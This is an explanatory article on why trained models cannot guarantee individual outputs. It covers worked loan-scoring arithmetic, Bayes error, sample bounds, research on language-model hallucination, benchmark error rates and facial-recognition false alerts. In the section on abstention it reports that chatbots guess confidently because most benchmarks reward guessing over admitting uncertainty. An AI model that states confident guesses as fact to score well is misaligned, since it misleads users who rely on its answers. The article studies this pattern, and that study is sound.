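# Why trained models cannot give their programmers certainty about individual outputs

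## What would it mean to be certain about a model's output?

A trained model is a computer program whose numerical parameters come from fitting data. Programmers choose the data and write the fitting procedure, but they don't write the parameters. Banks use such models to score loan applications, email providers use them to filter spam, and chatbots run on very large ones. The methods that produce trained models are called machine learning.

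The developer of a trained model can usually measure how often it errs by running it on thousands of cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. The developer can't tell from that count whether the next output will be a mistake, or why the model produced any particular output. People expect more than this from software because most software works differently.

### Written rules and trained models

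Suppose a bank employee writes a rule to refuse any applicant whose debt ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) is above 0.7 and who has missed at least one payment. When a refused customer complains, the employee can point to the line in the file and say who chose 0.7 and why. If 0.7 was a poor choice, the employee can change it and know exactly which applicants the change affects.

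Programmers don't write a trained model's rules line by line. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI governance, explains that in conventional programming people write the rules that turn inputs into outputs, while in machine learning they write a learning algorithm that produces the rules from training data. The result is hard to read. *Wasted large language models* (2026) describes a model as essentially a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds in a certain way. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised the distinction between written and learned rules in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. The essay uses "Software 1.0" for code that a programmer writes line by line, and "Software 2.0" for the parameters, or weights, of a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic units), which an optimisation procedure finds by searching for values that fit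 a dataset.

*Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021) explains that a programmer debugs ordinary code by working out what happens on each line, whereas adjusting a trained model is largely trial and error. Karpathy notes in his essay that when a network fails on some rare kind of case, programmers add labelled examples of that case to the data instead of writing code for it.

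Systems can also fall between the two. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grade systems by how much the data shape the way input is turned into output. Hard-coded rules are at the bottom. At the next level, a person fixes the form of a formula and the data determine only its numbers. Above that, the data determine which inputs enter the formula, or how a decision tree branches. At the top are deep neural networks, where the data also shape how the network represents its input internally.

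The loan model below is one level above the hand-written rule. It is a useful test case because complexity cannot explain its errors.

### One loan applicant, worked by hand

The model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, here "will default" and "will not default". It uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring by November 2024. They write that logistic regression and its close relatives still dominate default prediction, mainly because people can interpret them.

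A feature is a property of the input that the model uses. This model has two, the debt ratio and the number of missed payments, and three parameters, which for the sake of easy arithmetic are −2, 1.5 and 1. An applicant arrives with a debt ratio of 0.8 and one missed payment:

z = −2 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 1 = 0.2

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

The second line is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, so the bank can treat the result, called the score, as an estimated probability of default. To turn the score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold above which the classifier gives a positive answer. With the threshold at 0.5, the answer is "will default", and the bank refuses the loan.

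Anyone can check every step of this calculation and work out what would have changed the result. Without the missed payment, z would be −0.8, the score would be 0.31, and the applicant would get the loan. Even with the missed payment, the score would fall below the threshold if the debt ratio were below about 0.67. Schwartz and colleagues explain that in a logistic regression, a one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds by e raised to that feature's parameter. One more missed payment therefore multiplies any applicant's odds of default by about 2.7.

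Even if the score is accurate, the refusal may still be wrong. Suppose that 55 of every 100 applicants with exactly these two values default. The bank refuses all 100, including the 45 who would have repaid. No classifier using only these two features could tell the two groups apart, because their values are identical. Statisticians use the term "Bayes error" for the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the given inputs.

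"Positive" means the class the classifier is testing for, which here is default. A refused applicant who would have repaid is therefore a false positive, and an accepted applicant who defaults is a false negative. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the same terms for spam filters. It warns that the score is not the ground truth, and that 0.5 should not be the automatic threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In lending, a missed default costs the lender vastly more than a wrongly predicted one, according to *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), so a real bank would have reason to refuse applicants at scores well under 0.5. A person chooses that threshold, and it is the only part of this classifier that works like a hand-written rule.

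### Where the parameters come from

The value of 1 for a missed payment came from training; nobody at the bank chose it. The training data are records of past borrowers, each with its features and known outcome. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest total error on those records. The measure of error is called the loss.

Suppose a past borrower had the same debt ratio of 0.8 and the same single missed payment, but repaid. The usual loss for a borrower who repaid is minus the natural logarithm of one minus the score. This is 0.80 at a score of 0.55 and 4.6 at a score of 0.99, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. Training nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, one nudge on this borrower changes the parameters from −2, 1.5 and 1 to roughly −2.05, 1.46 and 0.95, and the score drops from 0.55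 to 0.51. A real training run does this repeatedly over all the records until the loss stops falling.

The same adjustment also changes the model's outputs for other applicants. The output for an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3 and two missed payments falls from 0.61 to 0.57, although the calculation used no information about such an applicant. This is a large part of why correcting a trained model feels so different from editing a rule.

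Low error on the training data proves little, since the parameters were chosen to fit those records. Developers therefore hold back some cases as test data and measure the finished model on them. Poretschkin and Naeven did this with a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, which *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) calls one of the most widely used benchmarks for credit risk. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and built two scorecards with logistic regression. They grouped the values and selected the features by hand for one scorecard, and automated both steps for the other.

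The patterns in such data are real but have exceptions. In one table of training records, 9.1% of the borrowers with monthly incomes between 2,692 and 4,000 defaulted, against 4.4% of those with 9,900 or more. That difference is useful, but 613 people in the high-income group still defaulted. The accuracy figure for each finished scorecard is the probability that it gives a random defaulter a riskier score than a random borrower who did not default. It was 0.850 for the scorecard made by hand and 0.852 for the automated one. Although a person can read either scorecard in full, each puts about 15 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

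### Four things a programmer might want to know

"Can the programmer be certain about the output?" runs together several questions, which have different answers.

- Which output will this input produce? For the loan classifier the answer is certain. Anyone with the three parameters and a calculator gets 0.55, every time. The repeatability belongs to the finished model, though, and doesn't automatically extend to the training that made it. Random elements in training can cause two similar runs to produce vastly different results, as *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out.

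- Is the output correct? The parameters can't settle this. Only the borrower's later conduct can, and *Introduction and Historical Development*, the opening of an online book on credit scoring, notes that the evidence arrives months or years after the decision, and often only for the applicants whom the lender accepted. For the applicant refused at 0.55 it will probably never arrive. The employee with the hand-written rule is in the same position, since that rule also refuses this applicant, and its author doesn't know either whether the applicant would have repaid.

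- Why did the model produce this output? Here the loan classifier does very well. The starting value contributed −2, the debt ratio 1.2 and the missed payment 1, and there is nothing else in the sum. This is a complete account of the computation. It is no account of the applicant's life, and if someone asks why a missed payment should weigh 1, the only reply is that this value helped to give the lowest loss on past borrowers.

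- What will the model do on inputs nobody has tried yet? The formula covers them all. One can prove, for instance, that an extra missed payment never lowers the score. One can also see trouble coming: if a clerk types a debt ratio of 80 where 0.8 was meant, z becomes 119 and the score is practically 1, with no warning. What the formula can't show is how often the answers will be right among applicants unlike those in the data. Models trained in one environment can become nearly useless after small changes in it, according to *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education*.

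So a programmer can know everything about the loan classifier and still not know whether a given refusal is a mistake. Conversely, a large model can translate a sentence perfectly even though nobody can explain how it did so.

Writers often treat these questions as one. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a law review note, compares machine learning to coaching and concludes that the developer "cannot predict how the artificial intelligence will solve the tasks" it encounters. This claim is about untried inputs to software that keeps learning after it is sold, so it doesn't fit a loan classifier whose parameters stay fixed after training. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, makes a different claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that an ordinary program does what it does because a human specifically programmed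 it to, whereas the developers of a generative system don't know precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually right. His complaint is mostly about not knowing the reasons for an output, and it would still apply if the system returned the same words every time.

### How a language model fits the picture

A language model is a trained model that continues text. Its input is the text so far, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses them to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a many-class version of the logistic function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate step then chooses one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

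Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the model assigns 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and the rest to other tokens (again, invented numbers). If the program chooses by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, it will print "Sydney" about 15% of the time. A programmer who knew every parameter and had computed the probabilities exactly would not know which word the program would print. If the program instead always takes the most probable token, there is no random draw, but for some other question the most probable token will be false, and the program will print it on every run.

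The terms "training data", "loss" and "probability" carry over from the loan case when the output is a page of prose. But "false positive" has no obvious counterpart unless someone first reduces the page to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular statement in it is true.

The largest change is in what anyone can say about the reasons for an output. The loan classifier has three parameters, two of which apply to properties that a bank employee would recognise. *Regulatory Markets* mentions language models with billions or even trillions of parameters. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), such models learn their own strategies during training, and these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word. It says the strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Each computation is as simple as 1.5 × 0.8, and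 a person could check any one of them, but none of the numbers comes with a label like "missed payments" to show what it represents.

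## Why does a trained classifier make errors at all?

The loan classifier wrongly refuses 45 of every 100 applicants who have a debt ratio of 0.8 and one missed payment, and no rule using the same two features could do better. A classifier can also make mistakes that a better one would avoid, for instance because it learned from too few examples. Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the part of the error rate that no rule with the same inputs could remove, and "reducible error" for the rest.

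### The error rate of the best possible rule

A bank could know exactly what share of applicants default for every combination of debt ratio and missed payments and still make mistakes. If it gives the same answer to all applicants with the same values, it will be wrong about either those who default or those who repay. In a group where 55% default, accepting everyone means 55 mistakes per 100 applicants and refusing everyone means 45, so a bank that wants the fewest mistakes refuses them all. Refusing a random 55% of the group would lead to more mistakes, 49.5 per 100 on average.

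The decision for one group doesn't affect any other group, so picking the likelier class in each group gives the lowest error overall. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error. Hladká and Holub (2021), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, give the formula:

Bayes error = 1 − E(max_y Pr(y | x))

Here Pr(y | x) is the probability of class y given the inputs x, the maximum selects the most likely class, and E averages over all inputs, weighted by how common they are. If half of a bank's applicants belonged to the group above and half to a group in which 10% default, the Bayes error would be 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 27.5%.

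The same reasoning works for measurements on a continuous scale. Suppose a machine sorts two equally common kinds of seed, A and B, by a single measurement. The measurements of A follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0, those of B follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a measurement x, the odds of B against A are the ratio of the heights of the two curves:

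e^(−(x−2)²/2) / e^(−x²/2) = e^(2x−2)

The odds are even at x = 1, so the best rule is to answer "A" below 1 and "B" above it. This boundary is one standard deviation above the mean of the normal distribution for A seeds, so 15.9% of A seeds fall on the wrong side. By symmetry, so do 15.9% of B seeds, which makes the Bayes error 15.9%. For an individual seed, the chance of error is 50% at x = 1 but only 1.8% at x = 3, where the odds are about 55 to 1 in favor of B.

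These odds make the probability of B equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−(2x−2))), which is a logistic regression with intercept −2 and slope 2. So a logistic regression can represent the best rule exactly, in a form anyone can read, but it still misclassifies about one seed in six.

Suppose we add a second measurement that has the same means and standard deviation as the first and is independent of it within each kind of seed. The best rule now adds the two measurements. Their sum has mean 0 for A and 4 for B, with a standard deviation of √2, so the boundary is at 2, which is 1.41 standard deviations from either mean. The error drops from 15.9% to 7.9%. Three such measurements would bring it to 4.2% and ten to about 0.08%, but no finite number would bring it to zero. Independence is the favourable case, since real features tend to carry some of the same information. If the second measurement only repeated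 the first, the error would stay at 15.9%.

The Bayes error therefore depends on the inputs as well as the task, and a developer can sometimes lower it by measuring different inputs. A lender can do less to lower it, because some causes of default, such as losing a job the following year, haven't happened when the applicant applies.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so developers have to estimate the Bayes error. Hladká and Holub suggest looking for identical inputs in the data and checking whether they all have the same label. *Bayes Error Rate*, from the documentation for the software tool DataEval, describes estimates that compare each example with its nearest neighbours. An engineer who needs 80% accuracy might use them to find out whether it is achievable from the available images, and change the problem if it isn't. The documentation shows handwritten digits that even people struggle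 to read. However, a clear digit with the wrong label affects these estimates in the same way as an ambiguous digit.

### Errors that come on top

The seed sorter's error rate is as low as 15.9% only if its boundary is at exactly 1. Training estimates the boundary from a sample, and with a small sample the estimate may by chance be 1.3, which raises the error rate to 16.9%. The extra percentage point is reducible error, which a larger sample would probably shrink.

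More data doesn't help when the model can't represent a good rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of using a straight line to separate the inside of a circle from the outside. Its example from language is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

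In a newer case, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues point out that these models receive text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes counting letters harder. Because R1 could count them, they attribute most of V3's error to the model rather than the question.

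Wrong labels are another source of error. Suppose one in five B seeds is recorded as an A. A method that fits these records as well as possible will put the boundary at about 1.26, because some of the seeds labeled A have high measurements. The true error with that boundary is 16.6%. More records of the same quality would not correct the mistake, because the boundary would stay near 1.26.

Finally, errors can come from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is used on. If the sensor drifts after training so that every measurement comes out 1 too high, the old boundary misclassifies half of the A seeds and 2.3% of the B seeds, 26.1% on average. The Bayes error is still 15.9%, but achieving it now requires a boundary at 2. *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan 2022), an essay on law and machine learning, cites two conditions for learning that come from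 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant: there must be a regularity to learn, and the context must stay sufficiently similar. Fagan gives the example of the board game go. If a human champion changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained.

Shift also affects chatbots, since facts go out of date. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the British fact-checker Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

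### What a sample can guarantee

Valiant also founded a theory of how many examples are enough to learn a rule. Its simplest result applies to a finite set H of candidate rules, under three assumptions: at least one rule is perfect, the m training examples are drawn independently from the same source as future cases, and training picks a rule that makes no mistakes on those examples. Training could still pick a bad rule that got every example right by luck.

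Call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. The chance that one particular bad rule gets m examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With |H| candidates, the chance that any bad rule slips through is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose 20 yes-or-no settings define a rule, so there are 2^20, or about a million, candidate rules. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 100 × (13.86 + 4.61), or about 1,850 examples. The developer can then be 99% confident that the chosen rule errs on at most 1% of future cases. Over a million cases, that allows 10,000 errors, and the bound does not identify which cases those will be.

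Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional examples here than increasing accuracy. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 2,770 examples, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of δ. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the requirement tenfold, and no number of examples is enough for ε = 0.

For the seeds, no candidate rule is perfect, so a different version of the bound applies. To be 99% confident that every candidate's error on the sample is within one percentage point of its true error, the developer needs about 96,000 examples. Even then, the guarantee is only that the chosen rule's error rate will be close to the best candidate's, which may be high.

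Large networks have so many possible settings that the simple bound is not very informative for them. For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, the bound is about 2.2 billion training examples. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary, and such networks often do well with far fewer.

### Does every classifier make errors?

Whether a whole number is even depends only on its last digit, so a classifier that receives the digits has a Bayes error of zero, and a one-line program achieves it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) makes the same point about comparisons such as 572 < 120523. There is no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, because it can learn the rule behind them. A model may still get them wrong if training finds a rule that works only for most numbers.

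It is much harder to show that a trained model never makes errors than to build such a model. The sample bound also applies to testing a single finished model, where |H| = 1. If the model makes no mistakes on about 3,000 test cases, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1%. To show that the rate is zero, the developer needs a proof or a domain small enough to check every input.

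So "always" is too strong, though it reasonably describes many of the tasks people use trained models for. Fagan argues that errors will persist wherever people keep innovating, and that closed domains such as chess are different. He says explicitly that he doesn't try to validate this scheme, but the distinction fits the mathematics. The position on a chess board determines the legal moves, but loan applicants with identical application forms may not all repay.

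### From classifying statements to producing them

A language model produces text instead of choosing between two classes, but each statement it could produce is either valid or not. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this to apply the theory of classification errors to false statements. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained further to be an assistant. Even if everything in its training text were true, the model would still produce false statements, often called hallucinations.

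Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The model assigns each statement a probability of printing it. Now give the model a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid statements, as common in the quiz as in the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. The model serves as a classifier by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The result is:

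err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the rate at which the model prints false statements.
- err_iiv is its error rate on the quiz. Guessing would give 0.5, which is why the factor 2 makes sense: a model that can't tell valid from false at all may print falsehoods nearly all the time.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
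- δ measures miscalibration and has nothing to do with the δ in the sample bound. It is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold of 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output above it.

The proof covers the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model prints it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid statements that make up some share of the training text, then statements below the threshold must make up the same share of its output, to within the gap δ. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that share must be false statements.

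Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after the initial training, because training reduces the loss. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss further.

Birthdays illustrate the bound because a model cannot work out a person's birthday from anything else in its training text. DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, but on three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

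Suppose 20% of the birthday questions put to a base model concern people whose birthdays aren't in its training text. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For the missing people, the model can only spread its probability evenly over the year, so each date's probability falls just below the threshold. The model therefore rejects their true birthdays on the quiz, and these make up 10% of the items. With δ = 0, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.95%, since it guesses a missing person's birthday correctly once in 365 tries.

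A developer can't count the facts missing from a text, but can estimate how often missing facts would come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once. This uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing, in which the probability that the next draw will be something new is close to the share of the sample that consists of things seen only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give a false answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Their full theorem subtracts several corrections, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

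Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar bound a year earlier. They predicted from it that calibration should not lead a model to invent references, because titles of books and articles usually appear many times in a large body of text. At the time, chatbots were notorious for inventing references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, relaying a report in *Nature*, describes a retest of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest almost never cited a nonexistent source. This fits the prediction, but better training or access to search could also explain it, and the analysis comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

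### Are false statements inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any language model will make errors, whatever its design or training data. Their proof lists all the models in a column and all possible questions in a row. They then define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A stronger version of the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

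The proof is valid, but it relies on a truth chosen to make the models fail, and it doesn't establish how often anyone would ask the questions they get wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply on the second point. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on forever. A model that gets everything after question 20 wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but it fails less than once in a million uses. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes. They conclude that when false answers are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. The theorem doesn't show that enough good data exist for any particular use.

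Kalai and colleagues give a different reason why errors are not inevitable. A program could look up answers in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never have to say anything false. Their bound still holds for such a program, because its output differs so much from ordinary text that δ is large. They therefore regard errors as inevitable only for base models.

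Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, doubt that a model that writes freely can avoid errors by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model makes statements absent from its training data, and prove that any innovation leads to false statements with high probability. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model can be right about a case it has never seen.

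*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) starts from the classical result that no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question in a sufficiently expressive field of mathematics. A system that must always answer yes or no will therefore sometimes be wrong. If it may say "I don't know", it can avoid every error by saying so every time, so what matters is its coverage, meaning how much it can answer.

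Imamura shows that coverage is also limited. For any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every question. Like the diagonal argument, Imamura's result is about the worst case and doesn't predict an error rate.

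Today's chatbots can answer "I don't know", but they still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a benchmark, a model that is 60% sure of an answer would score 0.6 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, guessing would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

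### Error rates measured in 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong guesses. It consists of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, which a language model generated from authoritative sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong.

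The rates differ widely between models. In June 2026 the personal blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) relayed figures of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A copy of the results from April, published by Artificial Analysis, shows that GPT-5.5, one of the models most likely to guess, also had the highest accuracy at that time, 57%. If both figures describe the same configuration, it answered 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and declined about 6%.

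Later models abstain more. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a net score of 54 for Carbon, the best at its release, on a scale from −100 to 100. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and left the other 37% unanswered. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in late 2025 only four of 40 models had scored above zero, and the best had 13. Those models took an older version of the test, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Carbon's.

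Updates don't always reduce errors. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. By OpenAI's measurements, the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart.

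Full Fact found that the five chatbots were usually right on everyday questions, but some of their errors were subtle. When asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on 1 August. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.

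## Why can false positives not be tuned away?

If a bank's classifier refuses too many applicants who would have repaid, the bank can raise the threshold to refuse fewer of them, but it will then accept more applicants who default. Every classifier that compares a score with a threshold has this problem unless the scores of the two classes don't overlap.

### Four outcomes and the rates computed from them

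Suppose the B seeds from the sorting example are a weed that the machine should remove, so "B" is the positive answer. If the operator moves the boundary from 1 to 2, a batch of 1,000 seeds of each kind should give about these results:

| | Machine answers "B" | Machine answers "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B seeds | 500 true positives | 500 false negatives |
| 1,000 A seeds | 23 false positives | 977 true negatives |

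Three rates matter most:

- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, here 500 / 1,000 = 50%.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, here 23 / 1,000 = 2.3%.
- Precision is the share of positive answers that are right, here 500 / 523, or about 96%.

The true positive rate and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, so they don't depend on how common the weed is. Precision depends on it because it uses both rows. In a batch with 10 B seeds and 1,000 A seeds, the same machine would remove 5 weeds and 23 good seeds, and its precision would be 18%.

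### The curve of all thresholds

Each threshold gives one pair of true and false positive rates. Engineers plot all the pairs as a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. A threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing gives the point at the bottom left, and one so low that it flags everything gives the point at the top right. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, while random scores give the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

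For the seeds, some points on the curve are:

| False positive rate | B seeds found with one measurement | B seeds found with two independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 15.9% | 84.1% | 96.6% |
| 2.3% | 50.0% | 79.6% |
| 0.13% | 15.9% | 43% |

Changing the threshold moves the machine up or down within a column, where fewer false positives always come with fewer weeds found. Adding the second measurement moves it to a different column, where it finds 80% of the weeds instead of 50% at a false positive rate of 2.3%.

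The gain comes from new information about each seed. Rescaling the old score would not help, because any change that keeps the seeds in the same order gives the same curve. Even if the score were the exact probability of B, the curve would miss the top left corner, for the same reason that the Bayes error isn't zero.

The area under the curve is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, which is the accuracy measure used earlier for the credit scorecards. For the seeds, it is 0.92 with one measurement and 0.98 with two.

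### Choosing a threshold by cost

The curve shows which combinations of errors are available. To choose between them, someone has to say how bad each error is.

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, c_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a case is positive. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

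p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed default costs the bank nine times as much as refusing a good customer, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The bank would then refuse the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.8 and no missed payments, whose score was 0.31. Of 100 such applicants, 31 would default. Accepting them all would cost 31 × 9 = 279 units and refusing them all would cost 69, so the bank should refuse them all, even though 69 would have repaid.

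This formula works only if the score is a probability. Face recognition software produces a similarity score instead, and a similarity of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that two photographs show the same person. Whoever sets the threshold for such software has to use measured error rates and an estimate of how common true matches are.

### When the target is rare

Suppose 1,000,000 people walk past a camera and 100 of them are wanted. The system flags 90% of the wanted people and 0.1% of the others. It produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (999,900 × 0.001), so only about 8% of the alerts (90 of 1,090) are right.

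In general, with a base rate π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is wanted by 900, because wanted people set off alerts 900 times as often as others (90% against 0.1%). But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they end at only about 1 to 11. If 100,000 of the million people were wanted, the same system would produce 90,000 true alerts and 900 false ones, and 99% of its alerts would be right.

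To make half of the alerts right when 100 people in the million are wanted, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 11,000 while the system still found 90 of the wanted people. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a camera that never raised an alert would be wrong about only the 100 wanted people, while the working system is wrong about 1,010 people.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is a realistic example. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to British forces, suggests that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most situations, according to *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that a 0.1% rate would produce 100 false alarms among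 100,000 people, IT Brief Australia reports.

### Live face recognition in London and Western Australia

Actual police systems have done much better than this in recent trials and deployments. London's cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the total number of alerts at 2,077.

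The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final totals for a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026.

| | London | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |

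Both forces advertise false positives as a share of the faces scanned. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, and that figure is more than a thousand times larger in both places.

The comparison also shows the effect of the base rate. Western Australia's false positive rate was only about twice London's, but its share of wrong alerts was more than six times as high because true alerts were also rarer, at about one in 4,900 faces against one in 1,450 in London. At the College of Policing's false positive ceiling of 1 in 1,000, London's three million faces would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, more than the 2,067 true ones.

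London's share of wrong alerts used to be far worse. South West Londoner reports from deployment records that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. More recent counts are also low:

- The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* mentions 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", apparently 2025.
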